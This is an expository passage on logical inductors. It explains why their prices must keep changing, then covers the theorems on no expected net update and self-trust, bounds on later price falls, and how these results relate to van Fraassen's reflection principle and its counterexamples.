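We can still require a market to be certain of a sentence once a proof of it has appeared. Suppose that on day n a market gives a price of 1 to exactly the sentences in D_n, the theorems with proofs of at most n characters. For this market, χ_n amounts to "this sentence has no proof of n or fewer characters". If χ_n had such a proof, its price would be 1 and the theory would also refute it, so a consistent theory has no proof that short. The theory can prove χ_n by checking every string of up to n characters, and this proof is longer than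 n characters. The market becomes certain of χ_n when that proof appears, after day n. Gödel's original sentence puts no limit on the length of the proof, and a consistent theory never proves it.

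## How a logical inductor learns that its prices will change

The same program sets today's prices and next year's, so a theory that can describe today's prices can also describe next year's. A logical inductor therefore has prices for sentences about its own later prices. It can become nearly certain that a particular price will change. But it can't keep expecting the price to rise or fall on average, because the gap between its current price and the later price it expects shrinks toward zero.

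### Why prices have to keep moving

Results already given imply that no logical inductor over Peano arithmetic has the same prices every day. If one did, its price for each sentence would equal its limit price, which is 1 exactly when the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by reading its price, which no program can do. The prices also can't all stop changing after some day. If they did, the market would differ from a constant one on only finitely many days, so the constant market would also be a logical inductor, by closure under finite perturbations.

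This proof works only if the market is computable. The argument in *No Constant Distribution Can be a Logical Inductor* also covers prices that no program can compute, including a logical inductor's own limit prices. It uses the binary tree of sentences mentioned earlier, which has one sentence on level m for each string of m bits, and exactly one true sentence on each level. If the prices on some level didn't add up to 1, a trader could make a riskless profit by buying or selling the whole level. If they do add up to 1, at least one of the 2^20 sentences on level 20 costs less than a millionth of a dollar.

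The trader that bets a dollar on each sentence in turn is more than a million dollars ahead in some world when it reaches that one. Its strategy relies on constant prices. If prices moved, it might get back less than it paid, and its losses could add up.

The tree must consist of sentences that the theory neither proves nor disproves. The post's author proposed using statements about consistency, but a commenter pointed out that some strings of bits would then describe no possible world. For example, if Peano arithmetic stays consistent when we add the axiom that it is consistent, then Peano arithmetic is consistent, so the first statement can't be true while the second is false. The commenter suggested using self-referential sentences instead.

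### Is the criterion too strong?

The post describes the result as worrying. A logical inductor's limit prices are coherent and give every theorem a price of 1, yet they fail a test that the inductor's cruder daily prices pass. The criterion seems to restrict how prices approach their limit, not only the limit itself. The post attributes this to the rule that no trader may have unbounded gains in any plausible world, however improbable. We can find a world where the trader has unbounded gains by always following the lower-priced branch of the tree, so that the price at least halves at each level. No program can list the sentences along that branch. If one could, uniform non-dogmatism would keep their limit prices above some fixed positive number.

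The post proposed two amendments, either counting only gains in a set of worlds with positive probability or counting only wealth that tends to infinity. Neither amendment lets constant prices pass.

Suppose a constant market prices every sentence on level m at 2^(−m), as if fair coins decided the branches. The trader holds each sentence in turn, including the true one, so in every world its wealth reaches 2^m − 1 dollars at some point on level m. These worlds together have probability 1, so requiring positive probability doesn't help.

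The commenter says that requiring wealth to tend to infinity doesn't help either, and sketches another trader. It looks for a sequence of sentences in which the conjunction of the first n costs at most 2^(−n) dollars. It spends 2^(−n) dollars on the nth conjunction, which buys at least one share. In a world where all the sentences are true, it ends up with infinitely many winning shares for less than a dollar. If a sentence turns out not to make the conjunction cheap enough, the trader sells the affected shares for what they cost and tries another sentence. The commenter doesn't work out the continuous version of this trader.

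If we adopt both amendments, however, the limit prices pass. If we weight the worlds by the limit prices, every trade at those prices is fair, so a trader's average net worth is always zero. If the trader is never more than $1 in debt, it can be $99 or more ahead in worlds with a total probability of at most 1%, and $999 or more ahead in at most 0.1%. So its wealth can't tend to infinity in a set of worlds with positive probability.

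I don't think the worry is a strong objection to the criterion. No program can post the limit prices of an inductor over Peano arithmetic, so the criterion doesn't exclude any reasoner that someone could build to post them. But the result shows that meeting the criterion is a poor measure of how good a single day's prices are.

### Putting a price on change

Let φ_n again be the sentence "the Ack(n,n)th digit of π is a 7", and assume that nobody can efficiently predict these digits. The price of φ_n on day n then tends to 0.1. To find a later day by which the price is close to the truth value, take a program that computes these digits, and let f(n) be n plus the number of steps it needs for the first n of them. By day f(n), a trader has had time to run the program. If the price of φ_n on day f(n) were wrong by a cent or more for infinitely many n, the trader could keep profiting from the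 difference. So for all large n, the price on day f(n) is within a cent of 0 or 1.

The letter χ_n stood for a different sentence earlier. Now let it be the sentence

"between day n and day f(n), the price of φ_n moves by more than 0.05".

If the digit is a 7, the price rises by about 0.9, and otherwise it falls by about 0.1. Both changes exceed 0.05, so χ_n is true for all large n. Each of these sentences has a proof in the theory that traces the inductor's computation up to day f(n). They are also quick to write down, because χ_n can refer to f(n) by the program that computes it instead of writing out a number that may be enormous. Provability induction then implies that the price of χ_n on day n tends to 1.

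If an inductor kept pricing χ_n at 60 cents, a trader could exploit it by buying these shares, without knowing any of the digits. So an inductor whose prices always change can't keep underestimating the probability that they will.

The inductor becomes certain of the change too early at most finitely many times, though. By the result on unsettled sentences, if the deductive process has not settled χ_n by day n, then the price of χ_n on that day is below 1, with at most finitely many exceptions.

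We can ask about the timing and direction of the change as well.

| Sentence about the price of φ_n, considered on day n | Its price tends to |
|---|---|
| "it will have moved by more than 0.05 by tomorrow" | 0 |
| "it will have moved by more than 0.05 by day f(n)" | 1 |
| "it will have risen by more than 0.05 by day f(n)" | 0.1 |
| "it will have fallen by more than 0.05 by day f(n)" | 0.9 |

Tomorrow's price for φ_n also tends to 0.1, since one more day does not help determine an Ackermann digit. For all large n, the sentence about a rise is true exactly when φ_n is true, so the prices of the two sentences must converge to each other. A fall is nine times as likely as a rise but a ninth as large, so the expected change is 0.1 × 0.9 − 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.

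### Why the expected change is zero

This cancellation is an instance of a general theorem by Garrabrant and colleagues. The theorem applies to any deferral function f, which assigns each day n a later day f(n) and which a program can compute in time polynomial in f(n). Examples are f(n) = n + 1, f(n) = 2^n and the function used for the digits of π. The limit on computing time lets a trader waiting for day f(n) recognise that day when it comes.

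Write E_n(X) for the inductor's expected value of a quantity X on day n, built from the prices of sentences "X > i/n" as in the previous section. For every efficiently computable sequence of sentences φ_n and every deferral function f,

P_n(φ_n) − E_n(P_f(n)(φ_n)) tends to 0 as n increases.

Garrabrant and colleagues call this "no expected net update". They prove the same for any efficiently computable sequence of quantities X_n between 0 and 1, under the name "expected future expectations":

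E_n(X_n) − E_n(E_f(n)(X_n)) tends to 0.

On day n, a trader can buy 1/n of a share in each of the n sentences "the price of φ_n on day f(n) is above i/n". Together, these shares pay whatever φ_n costs on day f(n), to within 1/n of a dollar. If φ_n then costs 63 cents, they pay about 63 cents. Their total cost on day n is the inductor's expected value for the later price.

Suppose that on day n a share of φ_n costs 10 cents and the bundle costs 15. A trader buys the share and sells the bundle, gaining 5 cents. By the introspection result, the inductor is accurate on day f(n) about that day's prices, so the bundle then costs nearly the same as the share. The trader sells the share and buys back the bundle, keeping about 5 cents whether both cost 2 cents or 98, without having to predict the price. If such gaps kept appearing, the trader could earn an unlimited amount by opening one position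 at a time.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove this the same way, but without constructing this trader. They first show that the two values agree on day f(n). They then apply a theorem called preemptive learning. Under this theorem, if the inductor's prices will always satisfy a relation later, they must already approximately satisfy it on day n.

Classical probability has a similar law. Suppose a detective thinks there is a 30% chance that she will find a glove. If she finds it, her probability that the butler is guilty will be 90%, and if she doesn't, it will be 20%. Her probability today must be the weighted average of these two values, 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 41%. The law holds because she has a list of the possible evidence and will update by conditioning on it. A logical inductor's prices also change because it has computed for longer, and it has no list of what it might work out. The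 theorem gives it the same property in the limit.

The inductor therefore can't postpone a price change that it can fully predict. If it has learned that it will later price a sequence of sentences at 80 cents, it must start pricing them at about 80 cents now. The theorem gives no rate of convergence, so it guarantees nothing about the price of a particular sentence on a particular day.

### Trusting a later price

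By the self-trust theorem of Garrabrant and colleagues, a logical inductor would follow its later price if it learned what that price was. An expected change of zero doesn't guarantee this, because a reasoner could expect no change on average and still believe that her future self will be confident about the wrong sentences.

Roughly, the inductor's probability for φ, given that its later price for φ will be above p, is at least about p. For example, even if it now gives φ a low price, it should consider φ at least 95% likely in the cases where it will later price φ above 95 cents.

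The exact statement replaces the supposition with a ramp. Let r_n = Ind_δ(P_f(n)(φ_n) > p_n), which is 0 if the later price is at most p_n and rises to 1 when the price exceeds p_n by δ. Here δ may depend on n, and so may the threshold p_n, which can also vary continuously with the market's prices. Write [φ_n] for the quantity that is 1 if φ_n is true and 0 if it is false. Then

E_n([φ_n] · r_n) ≥ p_n · E_n(r_n) − ε_n,

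for some ε_n that tends to 0. In the digit example with a threshold of 0.5, r_n is 1 when the digit is a 7 and 0 otherwise. The left side tends to 0.1 and the first term on the right to 0.05. Dividing by E_n(r_n), about 0.1, gives a conditional probability of 1, which is comfortably above 0.5.

We can divide like this only if E_n(r_n) stays away from 0. If the inductor's probability that its later price will exceed p_n approaches 0, both sides shrink towards 0 and the inequality doesn't constrain their ratio. So the theorem doesn't determine the inductor's conditional beliefs when the probability of the condition approaches 0.

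The ramp is there because of self-reference. Let φ_n be true exactly when its price on day f(n) is below 50 cents. Then "φ_n is true and its price on day f(n) is at least 50 cents" is refutable for every n, so the price of this conjunction tends to 0. A version of self-trust with a sharp threshold would be false, because it would require φ_n to be about 50% likely given that the later price is at least 50 cents. With a threshold of 0.49 and a narrow ramp, the theorem requires only that φ_n be at least about 49% likely when the later price is clearly above 49 cents. That is correct, because the later price will be extremely close to 50 cents and the inductor can't predict on which side.

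The same difficulty arises at a price of exactly 1. Let φ_n be true if and only if its price on day f(n) is below 1. If the inductor supposes that it will be certain of φ_n on that day, it should give φ_n a probability of 0, not 1. No ramp can pick out a price of exactly 1 and ignore those just below, so the theorem requires deference only to later prices above some threshold less than 1, not to later certainty alone.

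Garrabrant and colleagues trace the wish for this kind of trust back to David Hilbert's search for a logic that could justify its own methods. Gödel's work showed that strong forms of this trust are impossible in formal proof. A logical inductor avoids this obstacle because its trust is a matter of degree and allows for small errors near the threshold.

### How much change near-certainty allows

If the inductor prices φ_n at 0.99, then in the limit it can assign a probability of at most 10% to the price being below 0.9 on a later day f(n). Let L be the price of φ_n on that day. By no expected net update, the expected value of L is about 0.99, so the expected value of 1 − L is about 0.01. Whenever L is below 0.9, 1 − L is more than 0.1. If the probability of that were 20%, for example, the expected value of 1 − L would be at least 0.02, which contradicts the value of about 0.01.

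In general, if today's price is p, the probability that the later price will be below q is at most (1 − p)/(1 − q), plus an error that tends to 0.

| Price today | Later price below 0.9 | Later price below 0.5 | Later price below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | at most 50% | at most 10% | at most 5.6% |
| 0.99 | at most 10% | at most 2% | at most 1.1% |
| 0.999 | at most 1% | at most 0.2% | at most 0.11% |

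The inductor comes close to the 10% limit if it assigns nearly a 10% probability to the price dropping to just under 0.9, and the rest to the price rising to 1. If day f(n) is late enough to settle the sentence, the later price will be close to 0 or 1, so its average can be 0.99 only if the probability of a fall is about 1%. This is the case for the blocks of 7s, where the inductor is nearly certain of each sentence but should expect the price of a rare one to fall close to 0.

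These bounds also limit how often prices actually fall. Suppose that the price of φ_n on day n is always close to 99 cents. The theory can decide by computation whether the later price will be below 90 cents, so recurring unbiasedness applies to the sentence saying that it will. The proportion of days followed by such a fall must keep returning to 10% or less, and if it converges, its limit is at most 10%. So an inductor can't keep pricing new sentences near 99 cents and later drop half of them to 80 cents.

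As today's price approaches 1, the bound on the probability of a fall below 0.9 approaches 0. Smaller falls are still possible. For example, the inductor may predict that it will lower a price from 1 to 1 − 1/n², because the theorem allows errors that shrink to zero.

### Certain today, and sure of a lower price tomorrow

An inductor can still hold absurd combinations of prices on a few days. Suppose someone overwrites the prices on day 23 so that some sentence φ and the sentence "tomorrow's price of φ will be below 0.9" both have price 1. The market is then certain of φ and also certain that it will be less sure of φ tomorrow. A coherent Bayesian who updates by conditioning could never be in this position, because she would know that her certainty was permanent.

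If the price of φ returns to 60 cents on day 24, a trader that sold at a dollar can buy back and gain 40 cents per share without risk. But the trader gains only once, so the market can still be a logical inductor.

Suppose that, for an efficiently computable sequence φ_n, the market prices both φ_n and "the price of φ_n will be below 0.9 on day f(n)" at 1 on infinitely many days n. If the price falls as predicted, selling φ_n is profitable, and if it doesn't, the prediction was overpriced. A trader can profit in either case by selling one share of φ_n and a tenth of a share of the prediction, for $1.10 in total. It then buys back φ_n on day f(n) and waits for the deductive process to settle the prediction.

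| Price of φ_n on day f(n) | Gain on φ_n | Gain on the prediction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 40 cents | 0 | 40 cents |
| 0.89 | 11 cents | 0 | 11 cents |
| 0.95 | 5 cents | 10 cents | 15 cents |
| 1 | 0 | 10 cents | 10 cents |

The trader always gains at least 10 cents. If it opens one position at a time, its risk stays bounded while it waits, and its total profit has no limit. It can also phase in its orders, as continuity requires, because it still gains at least 8.9 cents when both prices are 99 cents. No logical inductor allows unlimited profit at bounded risk, so the combination can occur only finitely often along the sequence.

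Like the earlier results about sequences, this one covers only sentences that a trader can write down in time.

### Van Fraassen's reflection principle

Philosophers have a well-known principle about trusting one's future opinions. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 that a rational person's probabilities should satisfy

P_now(A | P_later(A) = r) = r.

Van Fraassen's reflection principle says that if someone supposes that tomorrow she will think rain 70% likely, she should think it 70% likely on that supposition. Averaging over the values her later probability might take shows that her probability now must equal her expected later probability. Van Fraassen defended the principle partly with a Dutch book spread over time, like the one for conditioning, and partly by comparing a statement of opinion to a promise. Someone who says "I promise, but I don't suppose I'll do it" undermines her own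 promise.

A logical inductor satisfies an approximate version of van Fraassen's equality, with a band of prices in place of the single value r. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the theorem on expected future expectations to cases where both quantities are multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1 that is set by the market's prices up to day f(n). If the factor is a ramp that picks out later prices between 0.6 and 0.7, it follows that the inductor's probability for φ_n, conditional on its later price for φ_n falling in that band, is between about 0.6 and 0.7. As with self-trust, this is informative only if the probability of landing in the band doesn't shrink to 0. The exact equality would fail for the sentence that is true when its own later price is below 50 cents, because a later price of exactly 50 cents makes it false.

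The standard objections to reflection are cases in which a person has good reason to distrust her future self. David Christensen imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Someone who has just swallowed it may expect to be 99% sure in an hour that she can fly. By reflection, supposing that the drug has this effect, she should be 99% sure now, but clearly she should not be.

William Talbott gives an example about forgetting. A man eating spaghetti for dinner is certain that he is having spaghetti. In a year he will have forgotten the meal, and will give a probability of perhaps 10% to having had spaghetti that night, based on how often he eats it. It would be silly for him to lower his probability to 10% now, while the plate is in front of him.

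An inductor can be in the drugged person's position. If every price is going to be set to 0 on day 23, the inductor may predict this on day 22. It can then price "1+1=2" at a dollar and also put a price of a dollar on the claim that tomorrow's price for "1+1=2" will be 0. The inductor is right to violate reflection here. The theorems permit this because they concern only the limit, but they rule out an endless series of such days. If every price were 0 on days 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, a trader could get a free share of "1+1=2" each time, and the market would not be a logical inductor.

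An inductor can forget any one theorem only temporarily. It also can't keep forgetting new theorems from an efficiently computable sequence, because of persistence of knowledge.

The counterexamples don't refute the theorems about logical inductors. But van Fraassen proposed his rule for people, whose later opinions can be affected by drugs or forgetting, so the theorems don't vindicate it. An inductor's trust in its later prices is justified because the logical induction criterion rules out recurring failures of this sort. A person who can't rule them out doesn't have that reason to defer to her future opinions.

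Christensen also questioned the Dutch book argument. If a husband thinks rain is 40% likely and his wife thinks it is 60% likely, a bookmaker can buy bets from him, sell them to her and take money from the household whatever the weather. Nobody concludes that either of them is irrational. Perhaps a sure loss from bets made at different times likewise shows only that a person's earlier and later selves disagree.

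The logical induction criterion assumes the other side of this dispute, since it counts every day's losses against the same market. But it ignores limited losses, so a pattern of disagreement counts as a fault only if a trader could profit from it without limit. Such a pattern is harder to excuse as an ordinary difference of opinion.

One common response to the counterexamples is to restrict the principle. R. A. Briggs's 2009 version applies to someone who is certain that she will update by conditioning on true evidence. A logical inductor doesn't update by conditioning, and it needs no assumption that it will reason well later. It learns to rely on its later prices because traders would otherwise profit from every predictable difference between those prices and today's.
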